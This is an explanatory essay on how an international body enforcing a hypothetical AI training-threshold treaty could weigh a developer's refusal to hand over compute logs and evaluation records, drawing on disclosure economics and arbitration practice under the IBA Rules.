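# Adverse inferences against AI developers who withhold proprietary evidence

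## What would it mean to hold a developer's refusal against it?

An adverse inference is a conclusion that withheld evidence would have been unfavourable to the party that withheld it. Judges and arbitrators draw this inference when one side of a dispute controls a document, has had a fair chance to produce it, and withholds it without a good reason. If an employer holds the only record of a worker's hours and will not show it, a court may accept the worker's own account. Trade authorities and arms inspectors face a similar choice, because they too must reach a finding whether or not the party under investigation cooperates.

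The same problem would arise under an international agreement to limit the training of advanced AI. Researchers have proposed several such agreements since 2023, most of which would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Somebody would have to decide whether a company had passed the limit. The company would hold most of the records that could settle the matter, and it would have a commercial reason to keep them private whether or not it had passed the limit.

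### A developer that will not open its records

Suppose a group of states has signed an agreement under which each state must halt a developer's training work once the developer crosses either of two thresholds, called triggers. A developer crosses the first when it uses more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computer chips carry out, in a single training run. It crosses the second when its own AI systems have at least doubled the pace of its research. An international panel of experts, the finding body, decides whether either has happened.

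The finding body opens an inquiry into one company and asks for three sets of records. The first is the compute logs of the latest training run, which record how many chips ran, for how long and on what task. The second is the transcripts of staff tests of what the model could do, and the third is the company's internal measurements of how much faster its research has become. The company refuses, and its lawyers reply that the logs would show rivals how it divides computing power among the stages of training, that the transcripts would disclose its test methods, and that the research figures are a trade secret. They enclose a signed statement that the company has crossed neither trigger.

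The agreement, the panel and both triggers are invented, but the first trigger has precedents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties on developers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act places models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a category of "systemic risk". Treaty proposals have generally used lower limits. In those that Scholefield and colleagues collected, regulation begins at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The second trigger represents thresholds based on what AI systems can do. It is less familiar in law, but some proposals already include "AI development" among the dangerous capabilities for which they would require tests.

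### What outsiders can see

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check from outside. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the main reasons: large training runs need physical clusters of chips in data centres, engineers can measure what those chips can do, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are much harder to monitor because anyone who has them can copy them.

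Seeing the hardware still leaves an outsider some way short of the answer. The total for a training run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of running time × share of peak speed actually achieved

Suppose that shipping records put 100,000 chips in the company's data centre, that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the building drew heavy power for 30 days. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the run used about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP and crossed the trigger. If they averaged 35%, it used about 9.1 × 10²⁵ and did not. An outsider can estimate the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run fairly well, but the average speed is in the company's logs.

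The logs also show what the chips were doing, which no estimate of total computation can reveal. The chips may have trained one model for a month, or several smaller ones in turn, or spent half their time answering customers' queries. Tamper-detecting power meters, one of the devices that the UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses, would not help because they cannot verify what was computed. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree on whether a threshold should count only the main phase of training or also the later computation that refines a model, and an investigator would need a breakdown by stage to apply either definition. A developer might also have rented computing capacity in another country, in which case the chips in its own building would be only part of the total.

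Outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish about their models' capabilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI report some results of dangerous-capability tests in the documents that accompany their models. Sofi (2026) observes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that laboratories publish evaluations of whether their models could enable a pandemic but do not typically detail whether the same models could assist a chemical attack. Outside researchers can test a product once it is on sale, but they cannot test a model still in training, which is the model a halt would concern.

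Research speed is the most private of the three. Outsiders see release dates, published papers and whatever executives claim in public. A company could measure its research speed by timing its engineers on standard tasks with and without AI, or by counting the experiments its systems complete unaided, but the results would exist only on its own servers.

When a developer refuses to provide evidence, its employees may be able to provide some instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections among four routes to verification, along with audits by people, software audit trails and mechanisms inside the hardware. Only the hardware mechanisms might eventually make a developer's cooperation unnecessary, but expert estimates of their feasibility range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The Board also holds that self-reporting cannot replace external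 oversight, which is relevant to the signed statement in the hypothetical. However, it acknowledges that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, so a developer that refuses on grounds of secrecy may be sincere.

### The legal terms

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if nobody establishes a fact. If the agreement places it on whoever alleges a crossing, the company in the hypothetical can win by withholding its logs, since nobody else can prove what they contain. Writers on AI disagree about where the burden should lie. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". On Miotti and Wasil's approach, a company that produces nothing loses, and the finding body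 doesn't need to infer what the missing logs contain. An adverse inference is useful when the burden lies on someone other than the party that has the evidence.

The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. Shipping records and power data that make a crossing 60% likely would be enough if the agreement requires "more likely than not", but would fall well short if it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

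A *prima facie case* is evidence strong enough to win unless the other side rebuts it. In the hypothetical, the chip count and the month of heavy power use would probably amount to one when combined with a former engineer's testimony that the whole cluster worked on one model at 40% of peak speed. The company could still answer it by disclosing its logs.

A *rebuttable presumption* is a rule that treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it. For instance, the agreement might provide that any run of 30 days or more on 100,000 advanced chips counts as a crossing unless the developer shows otherwise. The finding body would have to apply the rule in every case that fit it, whether or not the developer cooperated.

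An *adverse inference* leaves more to judgment than a presumption does. The finding body looks at the refusal, the reasons for it and the rest of the evidence, and may conclude that the compute logs would have contradicted the company's signed statement. If the trade-secret explanation is convincing, the body may draw no such conclusion. An adverse inference also requires that someone has withheld evidence, whereas a presumption can settle a case without any refusal.

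### Three claims that a refusal does not prove together

An official annoyed by a refusal can easily slide from "they are hiding something" to "they crossed the line" to "they have broken the agreement", but each claim needs its own support.

| Claim | What the finding body would need | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The withheld document is unfavourable to the developer | Grounds to think that the developer would have produced a helpful document | A reason for secrecy that applies whatever the document contains |
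| The developer crossed the trigger | Evidence as a whole that meets the standard of proof | Proof from any source that the run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP and research had not doubled in pace |
| The refusal is itself a breach | A duty in the agreement to hand over the records | An exception for trade secrets, or the absence of any such duty |

Only the first row is an adverse inference in the strict sense. How strongly a refusal supports that inference depends on how often a developer that had stayed below the threshold would also refuse.

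Most of the risk of error lies in the step from the first row to the second, because a document can be unfavourable in many ways. The company's logs might record 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is legal but close enough to invite closer scrutiny. They might also record a security failure, or work for a customer whose name the company had promised to keep secret. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise his argument, Righetti holds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The test transcripts could therefore contain many alarming successes without establishing that the company's research had doubled in pace. Even if a finding body assumed the worst about the transcripts, it would need corroborating evidence to make a finding on the trigger.

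The third row is independent of the other two. If the agreement obliges developers to open their records on request, even a company that trained only a tiny model commits a breach by refusing, and it should face whatever penalty the agreement sets for not cooperating. If the agreement contains no such duty, or exempts trade secrets, the refusal is lawful, though a fact-finding body might still give it some weight as evidence. Companies generally do not sign treaties, so a company's refusal may put its home government in breach, or it may put no one in breach.

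### No international body has this power

As of early December 2026, no international organisation can order any AI developer to hand over its training records and then rule on whether the developer has crossed a threshold that obliges it to stop. Any claim about what such a body could infer from a refusal therefore extrapolates from other fields.

The international inspectorate with the most relevant expertise has no authority over AI companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and a verification system backed by international law, but Sofi points out that it cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for external review. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes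 their job as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries.

At the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The General Assembly was due to hold an informal meeting on the subject on 15 December, ahead of a session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists enforcement power among the unsettled matters.

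The other place a finding body might one day originate is the talks between the United States and China, the main rivals in AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would not require either side to share test results, or to let a third party demand them.

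Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Trump afterwards announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

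Some regional and national powers over developers exist. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe and fine them for not complying, though the Act does not require anyone to halt training at a threshold. In the United States, each company that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September has agreed to hire its own external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No other government is a party to the accord.

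## Why would a refusal count as evidence at all?

A refusal is evidence that a developer crossed the trigger only if developers that crossed it refuse more often than those that did not. If every company refused every request on its lawyers' advice, the finding body would learn nothing from one more refusal. Otherwise, what it learns depends on how often each group refuses. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how to combine the two rates.

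### The two refusal rates

In odds form, the rule is:

odds of a crossing after the refusal = odds before the refusal × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a refusal is if the developer crossed than if it did not.

Suppose, for illustration, that the finding body puts the probability of a crossing at 20% before it asks for any logs. A developer that crossed would refuse 90% of the time, and one that did not would still refuse 60% of the time to protect its trade secrets. A refusal is therefore 1.5 times as likely from a developer that crossed. Among 1,000 such developers, 180 of the 200 that crossed would refuse, as would 480 of the 800 that did not. Of the 660 that refuse, 180 crossed, so a refusal raises the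 probability of a crossing from 20% to about 27%.

Now suppose the finding body offers protected disclosure, which lets a neutral expert see the logs without revealing them to rivals, and this cuts the refusal rate among innocent companies from 60% to 10%. The likelihood ratio becomes 9, and the odds that a refusing developer crossed rise to 2.25, a probability of about 69%. The developers that crossed refuse as often as before, but a refusal is now stronger evidence because only 80 innocent companies refuse, instead of 480.

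Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), an article on the economics of information, builds on the same formula. Milgrom calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the truth, and "bad news" if it shifts belief towards the worse possibilities from any starting point. A refusal can therefore be bad news and still fall well short of proof. If the finding body initially puts the probability of a crossing at 20%, it needs a likelihood ratio above 4 to conclude that a crossing is more likely than not. If the agreement required 95% certainty, the ratio would have to reach 76. With 90% of guilty developers refusing, the ratio would be that high only if no more than about one innocent developer in 85 refused.

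The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If shipping records and power data had already brought the probability of a crossing to 60%, a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 69%, and a ratio of 9 would raise it to 93%. This calculation assumes that refusal rates don't depend on the other evidence, which may not hold. An innocent company has more reason to open its logs when it knows the evidence against it is strong, so continued refusal in that situation would be stronger evidence of a crossing than the calculation assumes.

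Nobody can look up either rate, because no finding body has ever made such a request. But economists have modeled when a party with favorable evidence will disclose it, and this work gives some guidance on how often an innocent developer would refuse.

### Why silence unravels when disclosure is free

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows a product's quality, faces buyers who do not, and may say anything true about it. In his example, the seller sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the label gives no number, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since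 a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

The same argument applies to a finding body. Suppose each developer has a safety margin x that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that a developer has crossed the trigger if x is below 0.1. The finding body judges a developer that opens its logs by its true margin, and assumes a silent one has the average margin of all silent developers. Opening the logs has no drawback beyond revealing the margin.

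1. If everyone is silent, the average is 0.5. Developers with margins above 0.5 do better by disclosing.
2. The silent developers now have margins below 0.5 and average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose as well.
3. The average falls to 0.125, and those above 0.125 disclose. Of the developers still silent, 80% have crossed the trigger.
4. The average falls to 0.0625, and those above it disclose. Every developer still silent has now crossed.

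The process continues until only a developer with a margin of zero has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. It happens in the parties' reasoning and does not require successive rounds of disclosure. Grossman stresses that buyers need no previous experience with the seller. They only need to ask who would profit from saying nothing.

Milgrom proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, which he suggested could model regulatory decisions and courtroom battles as well as sales. His salesman has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium (when neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone), the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only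 a few pieces of data. In one equilibrium of that game, the salesman reports the most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A finding body with a small staff would be in much the same position if a developer offered it a selection of logs.

These results require strong conditions. Disclosure has to cost the developer nothing, the body making the finding has to be able to check what it receives, and everyone has to know that the developer holds the records. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

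False records would be particularly damaging to the inference. If half of the developers that crossed and would otherwise have refused sent doctored logs instead, and the finding body accepted them, the refusal rate among developers that crossed would drop from 90% to 45%. Innocent developers would still refuse 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio would be 0.75. A refusal would then lower the probability of a crossing from 20% to about 16%. The weight of a refusal therefore depends on how well the finding body can detect forgery in other developers' records.

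### What a trade secret does to the argument

Commercial confidentiality violates the condition that disclosure is free. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information that, if disclosed, reduces the present value of a firm's future cash flows. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of this kind stops the unravelling partway. Smith's Stanford University slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, present a simplified version of the model in which the cutoff is easy to derive.

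Keep the safety margins as before, but let a developer lose an amount c when it opens its logs, in the same units as the margin. Suppose that developers with margins below some cutoff T stay silent. Their margins are spread evenly between 0 and T, so their average is T/2, and the finding body treats each of them as having that margin. A developer that discloses is treated according to its true margin x but pays c, which leaves it with x − c. The developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so:

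T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c

A developer discloses if its margin is above 2c, because disclosing leaves it with more than c and silence leaves it with exactly c. If its margin is below 2c, it stays silent. When c reaches 0.5, the cutoff reaches 1, and even a developer with a perfect record gains nothing by opening its logs.

Every developer with a margin below 0.1 has crossed, so the share of silent developers that crossed is 0.1/(2c), capped at 100%.

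| Cost of disclosure (c) | Developers that stay silent | Probability that a silent developer crossed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Margins below 0.1 | 100% | No upper limit |
| 0.1 | Margins below 0.2 | 50% | 9 |
| 0.25 | Margins below 0.5 | 20% | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | All | 10% (the prior) | 1 |

If the cost of disclosure is 0.25, the finding body can be certain that a silent developer's margin is below 0.5. It can correctly infer that the withheld logs are less favourable than the average developer's, but four in five silent developers never crossed the trigger. Unfavourable logs are the weakest evidence of a crossing when secrecy is valuable.

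Innocent companies often accept a disadvantage to keep secrets. Smith cites two studies which found that firms frequently redact information from contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. He also cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about monetary amounts, locations or times. They attributed this to an unwillingness to reveal proprietary information. Such studies make a high refusal rate among innocent AI developers plausible, but they don't measure it.

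Assuming that disclosure costs the same for every developer and every document is a simplification. Smith points out that a firm has a motive to publish good news that would discourage its rivals, such as real progress on a technology, and to hide good news that would help them. On that reasoning, a developer should be more willing to reveal the total computation behind a model than a breakdown by stage, which could help competitors copy its methods, so refusing to give even the total would be more suspicious. The precision of the information also matters. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, recounts Verrecchia's result that the cutoff for disclosure falls as private information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. By analogy, silence about exact compute logs should count for more than silence about a rough internal estimate of research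 speed.

Triggers also differ from prices because a buyer can pay a little less for a slightly worse product, while a finding body must either order a halt or not. Suppose it orders a halt whenever a developer has more likely than not crossed the trigger, and a halt would cost the developer more than opening its logs. If developers expect the body to overlook refusals, even those with spotless records save money by refusing. Everyone then refuses, so a refusal carries no information and the body is right to overlook it. If developers instead expect any refusal to lead to a halt, those that stayed below the trigger open their logs and only those that crossed it refuse, so the body is right to order halts. Because either expectation is self-fulfilling, a rule announced in advance could change how much a refusal proves, but innocent developers would bear the cost of disclosure.

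Developers would probably prefer refusals to be normal. Smith shows that in the cost model, wherever two equilibria exist, the one with less disclosure leaves some firms better off and none worse off.

### Records that may not exist

A developer may also fail to produce a record because it has none. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Trade secrets cannot be the reason. Smith presents a model, based on this work and a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon, in which there is some probability p that a manager knows nothing and has no way to prove it. Managers with bad news can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones.

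With the same evenly spread margins and no cost of disclosure, the group of silent developers has two parts. A share p has no records and an average margin of 0.5. The other developers have records and margins below a cutoff T, and their average is T/2. The developer at the cutoff is indifferent when T equals the average margin of the whole silent group, and solving that equation gives:

T = √p / (1 + √p)

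If a quarter of developers have no records, the cutoff is one third, and 20% of the silent developers have crossed the trigger, the same figure as with a disclosure cost of 0.25. Even a small chance of missing records makes silence much weaker evidence. If only 4% of developers have no records, those with margins up to one sixth stay silent, and the probability that a silent developer has crossed the trigger is 50%, compared with 100% if everyone were known to have the records.

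According to Smith, disclosure costs are the likelier explanation for silence where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model may be appropriate where investors cannot tell whether they do. The two AI triggers in the hypothetical probably differ in this respect. A company that spends heavily on a cluster of chips almost certainly has logs of what the chips did, but it may never have measured whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. Failing to produce the logs would therefore be stronger evidence than failing to produce the measurement. An agreement could narrow the difference by requiring developers to make and keep both kinds of record, since a developer could then no longer innocently explain a refusal by saying that it had no record.

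Smith notes that p can also stand for managers who do not care about the price, which covers refusal on principle. If a quarter of developers would reject any international inspection regardless of what their logs contained, a refusal would raise the probability of a crossing only from 10% to 20%, the same as with missing records.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

The models assume that the receiver reasons correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested that assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game. A sender had private information and could either report it truthfully or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on the report or the silence. Participants were not allowed to talk, and were promised cash payments that depended partly on their own decisions, partly on other people's and partly on chance. The experimenters also asked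 participants what they believed about the other side.

In the disclosure game studied in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders reported favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as theory predicts when a game has not fully unravelled. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. The 2015 version of the paper adds that senders disclosed less often than the equilibrium predicts, and attributes the shortage of voluntary disclosure in real markets to consumers' failure to draw the right inference.

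Suppose that, in the safety-margin model, disclosure is free but a lenient finding body naively treats a silent developer as having the average margin of all developers, 0.5. Every developer with a margin below 0.5 then stays silent. The body believes that 10% of these silent developers have crossed, but the true figure is 20%. Its leniency leads it to underestimate the danger in the refusals it receives and encourages developers with middling but lawful records to refuse. In a theoretical paper on financial markets, Ebert and Schneider (2017) reach a compatible conclusion, that the incentive to disclose is very sensitive to how sophisticated investors are.

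A laboratory game is weak evidence of how an expert panel would behave. Panel members would have staff, legal advice and time to think, and a public controversy could make them too suspicious instead of not suspicious enough. But they would mostly lack the feedback that helped receivers in the game, who learned the truth over many rounds, because a panel would seldom learn what a withheld log contained.

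### Other reasons to say yes or no

Some motives for refusal do not fit the assumption that disclosure does a developer the same harm with every request. A company may refuse a harmless request from an international panel because it fears that agreeing would lead to demands from governments it trusts less. A developer could also have good reason to withhold logs that would help it show the finding body that it did not cross a trigger, because the same logs might help a plaintiff in a lawsuit.

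The fear of leaks to rivals depends largely on who is asking. A developer that would show its logs to a neutral expert in a sealed room might refuse to send copies to a panel whose members advise its competitors. That refusal would reveal more about the panel's security than about the developer's training run. Before giving a refusal any weight, a finding body would have to ask what it had offered in return for the evidence. Sometimes a company has no choice, as when a government forbids it to release its records, and the models then can't be used to infer the company's margin.

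Other motives lead guilty parties to speak. Smith observes that managers often disclose bad news, citing Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that standard models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often firms forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if bad news comes out late. If similar pressures led some AI developers to admit a crossing, fewer than 90% of those that crossed would refuse. If 70% of them refused, compared with 60% of innocent developers, a refusal would raise a 20% probability of a crossing only to about 23%.

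Grossman's article has a second model, in which a seller cannot cheaply prove a product's quality but can offer a warranty against an event that is easy to observe later, such as a car breaking down. Buyers infer that a seller who offers less than full cover has something to hide. An AI developer could similarly back its signed statement with a promise to pay a large penalty if later evidence showed that it had crossed a trigger. Signing would reveal no trade secret, so an innocent company would have little reason to decline, and a refusal to sign would be better evidence than a refusal to open the logs. This would work only if a false statement had a fair chance of being exposed, for example by a whistleblower or a later inspection.

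## When may an arbitral tribunal draw an adverse inference from withheld documents?

In international arbitration, companies, or a company and a state, agree to have one or more private arbitrators decide their dispute instead of a court. Arbitrators often face a party that will not hand over a document, and they have fewer remedies than judges do. Greenberg and Lautenschlager (2011), in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitral Practice*, point out that a tribunal cannot punish anyone for contempt or have the police seize papers. Some national laws let courts help, but this rarely works well in international cases.

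If a party refuses to produce a document, a tribunal can make that party pay more of the costs and can also draw an adverse inference. Shifting costs does not help an opponent who loses because the document is missing. Jun (2023), in *Adverse Inferences as Sanctions in International Arbitration*, cites the argument that a party would much rather pay for an arbitration it won by hiding a damaging document than share the costs of one it lost by producing it. A finding body for AI would probably have similarly limited options, since states are unlikely to let an international panel search a company's servers.

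### Rules that apply by consent

The usual reference point is the International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020). The association, a worldwide body of lawyers, has no power over arbitrations, so its Rules are soft law and apply only if the parties agree to use them or the tribunal decides to. The parties may adopt them in part, change them or treat them as guidelines, and mandatory national law overrides them. Greenberg and Lautenschlager observe that arbitrators widely accept them as reflecting normal practice even when nobody has adopted them.

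Parties who adopt the Rules without naming a version get the one in force on the date of their agreement. The clause on withheld documents was Article 9(5) in the 2010 version and became Article 9(6) in 2020, when the drafters inserted a new Article 9(3) on illegally obtained evidence.

Jun compares the rules of the institutions that administer arbitrations. The 2021 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) let a tribunal ask for more evidence but specify no consequence for a refusal. The 2016 rules of Singapore's arbitration centre allow any sanctions the tribunal thinks appropriate, and the American Arbitration Association's 2013 rules expressly mention adverse inferences. A tribunal may draw an adverse inference even under rules that don't mention one, as ICC tribunals have done.

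### From a request to an inference

Under the IBA Rules, a dispute over a document passes through five steps.

1. **Request.** One party asks the other for a particular document, or for a "narrow and specific" category of documents. It must explain why they are relevant to the case and material to its outcome, and why it thinks the other side has them.
2. **Objection.** The other party produces whatever it does not object to. It objects to the rest in writing and on time, and only on grounds that the Rules list.
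3. **Ruling.** If the parties cannot settle the matter themselves, either may ask the tribunal to rule. The tribunal may order production only if the issue is relevant and material, the request is in proper form and none of the listed objections applies.
4. **Non-production.** The party disobeys the order, or fails to produce a document to which it never objected in time.
5. **Inference.** If the failure is "without satisfactory explanation", the tribunal may infer that the contents would have been unfavourable to the party that held the document back.

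The International Bar Association's *Commentary on the revised text of the 2020 IBA Rules* (2021) explains that requests must be specific in order to prevent "fishing expeditions". A request for the compute logs of one training run between two dates would probably be specific enough, but a request for everything a company knows about the speed of its research probably would not. A tribunal may also ask for documents on its own initiative under Article 3(10), subject to the same objections, which is closer to what an investigating body would do.

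Article 9(6) covers documents, and Article 9(7) applies the same conditions to other evidence, including testimony. Because both articles use the word "may", the tribunal can find every condition met and still draw no inference. The inference concerns only the missing document, so the tribunal must still decide whether the opponent has proved its claim.

The Rules do not define a "satisfactory explanation". By the time a party disobeys an order, the tribunal has already ruled that no listed objection applies. An explanation can therefore succeed only if it is new, such as the discovery that a file is missing, or if the tribunal changes its view of an old one. *Australian Arbitration Week Recap* (McInerney, 2024) reports that a panel suggested an expert witness could help by testifying whether a business would normally create and keep the kind of document in question.

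### When the excuse is a trade secret

Article 9(2)(e) requires a tribunal to exclude a document from production on grounds of "commercial or technical confidentiality" that the tribunal finds "compelling". A developer could not meet this test merely by calling its logs a trade secret. The International Bar Association's commentary says that know-how, product formulae and business plans may qualify, especially when the parties are competitors or one party's conduct makes a leak likely. An international finding body would not be a competitor of the developer, so the developer would have to rely on the risk that the body would leak information to the developer's rivals.

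Article 9(2)(f) creates a similar ground for "special political or institutional sensitivity", which includes government secrets. The tribunal must also find this ground compelling. A state might invoke it for a developer with military customers.

A tribunal can order limited disclosure. Article 9(5) allows it to arrange "suitable confidentiality protection", and Article 9(2) lets it exclude only part of a document. According to the commentary, it may forbid further disclosure, order a redacted version, or restrict a document to the parties' lawyers ("attorneys' eyes only"). Gan and Kuek describe *China Machine v Jaguar Energy* as the first Singapore case to discuss confidentiality protection for documents produced in arbitration. Conventus Law (2018) reports that the judge called lawyers-only orders rare in international arbitration but held that the tribunal had not breached due process.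 The more protection a tribunal offers, the harder it is for a party to argue that its secrecy concerns are compelling.

A tribunal may need to know what a document contains to judge an objection to producing it. If arbitrators read the document and then uphold the objection, they cannot forget what they have read. In exceptional cases, Article 3(8) allows them to appoint an independent expert, bound by confidentiality, to read the document and report on the objection. The tribunal still rules on the objection. If it upholds the objection, the expert may not reveal the contents to the tribunal or the other side. Otherwise, the party should produce the document.

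If a tribunal upholds a party's objection to producing a document, it has no basis for an adverse inference. The party objected in time and the tribunal issued no order, so neither of the two situations in Article 9(6) applies. Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2018) explains that a justified refusal breaches no duty of good faith and so "forecloses" the inference. If the tribunal rejects the objection and orders production, a party that still refuses risks an adverse inference unless it has a satisfactory explanation.

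The *Dongwoo* case shows that a tribunal may reject a party's reason for objecting to a document order, yet later accept the same reason as an excuse for not complying. According to Greenberg and Lautenschlager, the claimant obtained an order for certain technical documents. The respondent objected that a contract with a third party required it to keep them confidential, but the tribunal rejected the objection and confirmed the order. When the respondent still did not comply, the tribunal heard both sides on whether to draw an adverse inference, decided that the respondent had a satisfactory excuse, and drew none. The claimant lost the arbitration and asked the Singapore High Court to set the award aside. In *Dongwoo Mann+Hummel Co Ltd v Mann+Hummel GmbH* (2008), the judge refused because the claimant had been free to argue for the inference, and a court reviewing an award cannot correct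 a tribunal's decision on that question even if it is wrong.

The two rulings in *Dongwoo* are compatible if they answered different questions. The tribunal could have thought the secrecy clause too weak to excuse the respondent from producing the documents, but still believed that the respondent refused because of the clause and not because the documents were damaging. But the respondent disobeyed an order and won, which gives later respondents little reason to obey similar orders. An AI agreement could prevent this outcome by providing that a confidentiality claim, once rejected, cannot later excuse a refusal. That would make refusing riskier, but it would also lead the finding body to draw adverse inferences from some refusals that are only weak evidence that the documents are damaging.

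### Adding weight or filling a gap

Greenberg and Lautenschlager distinguish inferences by how much the case depends on them. In one of their illustrations, a lender says that a borrower has repaid $500 of a $1,000 debt, and the borrower says $800. The borrower holds the receipt and will not produce it. A tribunal may believe the lender because of that refusal, but the lender's evidence was complete without the inference. Greenberg and Lautenschlager call such an inference "improper", though not as a criticism, and reserve "proper" for one that replaces a missing piece of proof without which the claim would fail.

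They give two examples of gap-filling inferences, freely modelled on ICC awards. In the first, a company bought ten shipments of raw materials, each with a laboratory report certifying its quality. It mixed the first six with other materials and sold them on before customers complained. It then tested the last four, which fell far below the contract standard. There were signs that the seller had conspired with the laboratory to forge the reports, and the seller defied an order to produce the documents behind them. The tribunal inferred that all ten shipments were substandard, although the buyer had no test results for the first six.

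In the second example, two shareholders set up a joint company, and one of them supervised a tender for construction work. It showed the other a chart on which one bidder had the lowest of four prices, but did not hand the chart over. Both sides later accepted that this was the only bidder. When the supervising shareholder refused to produce the chart and its supporting papers, the tribunal inferred that the chart existed and was deliberately misleading.

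Both kinds of inference could arise in the hypothetical AI inquiry. If a former engineer testified that the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, and the company's signed statement implied a lower figure, the company's refusal to produce the logs could help the finding body decide whom to believe. Without the engineer, nobody outside the company would know the speed, and the finding body would have to infer it from the refusal.

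Sometimes a tribunal does not need to draw an adverse inference because the party that withholds the evidence also has the burden of proof. *Principles of evidence in investor-state arbitration* (Duggal, 2019) discusses *Europe Cement v Turkey*, in which an investor claimed to own shares in a company but could not produce the original certificates when the tribunal ordered it to. The tribunal dismissed the case because the investor had not proved that it owned the shares.

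### Are Sharpe's five conditions all necessary?

The Rules establish that a tribunal may draw an adverse inference but offer little guidance on when it should. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth notes that arbitrators have no universal test. The best-known candidate comes from a 2006 article by Jeremy Sharpe, who derived it from the awards of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981 to settle claims between the two countries and their nationals. His conditions are:

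1. The party seeking the inference produces all the available evidence that supports it.
2. The other party has access to the evidence it is withholding.
3. The inference is reasonable, consistent with the facts on record and logically related to what the withheld evidence probably contains.
4. The party seeking the inference produces prima facie evidence.
5. The other party knows, or has reason to know, that it must produce evidence to rebut the inference.

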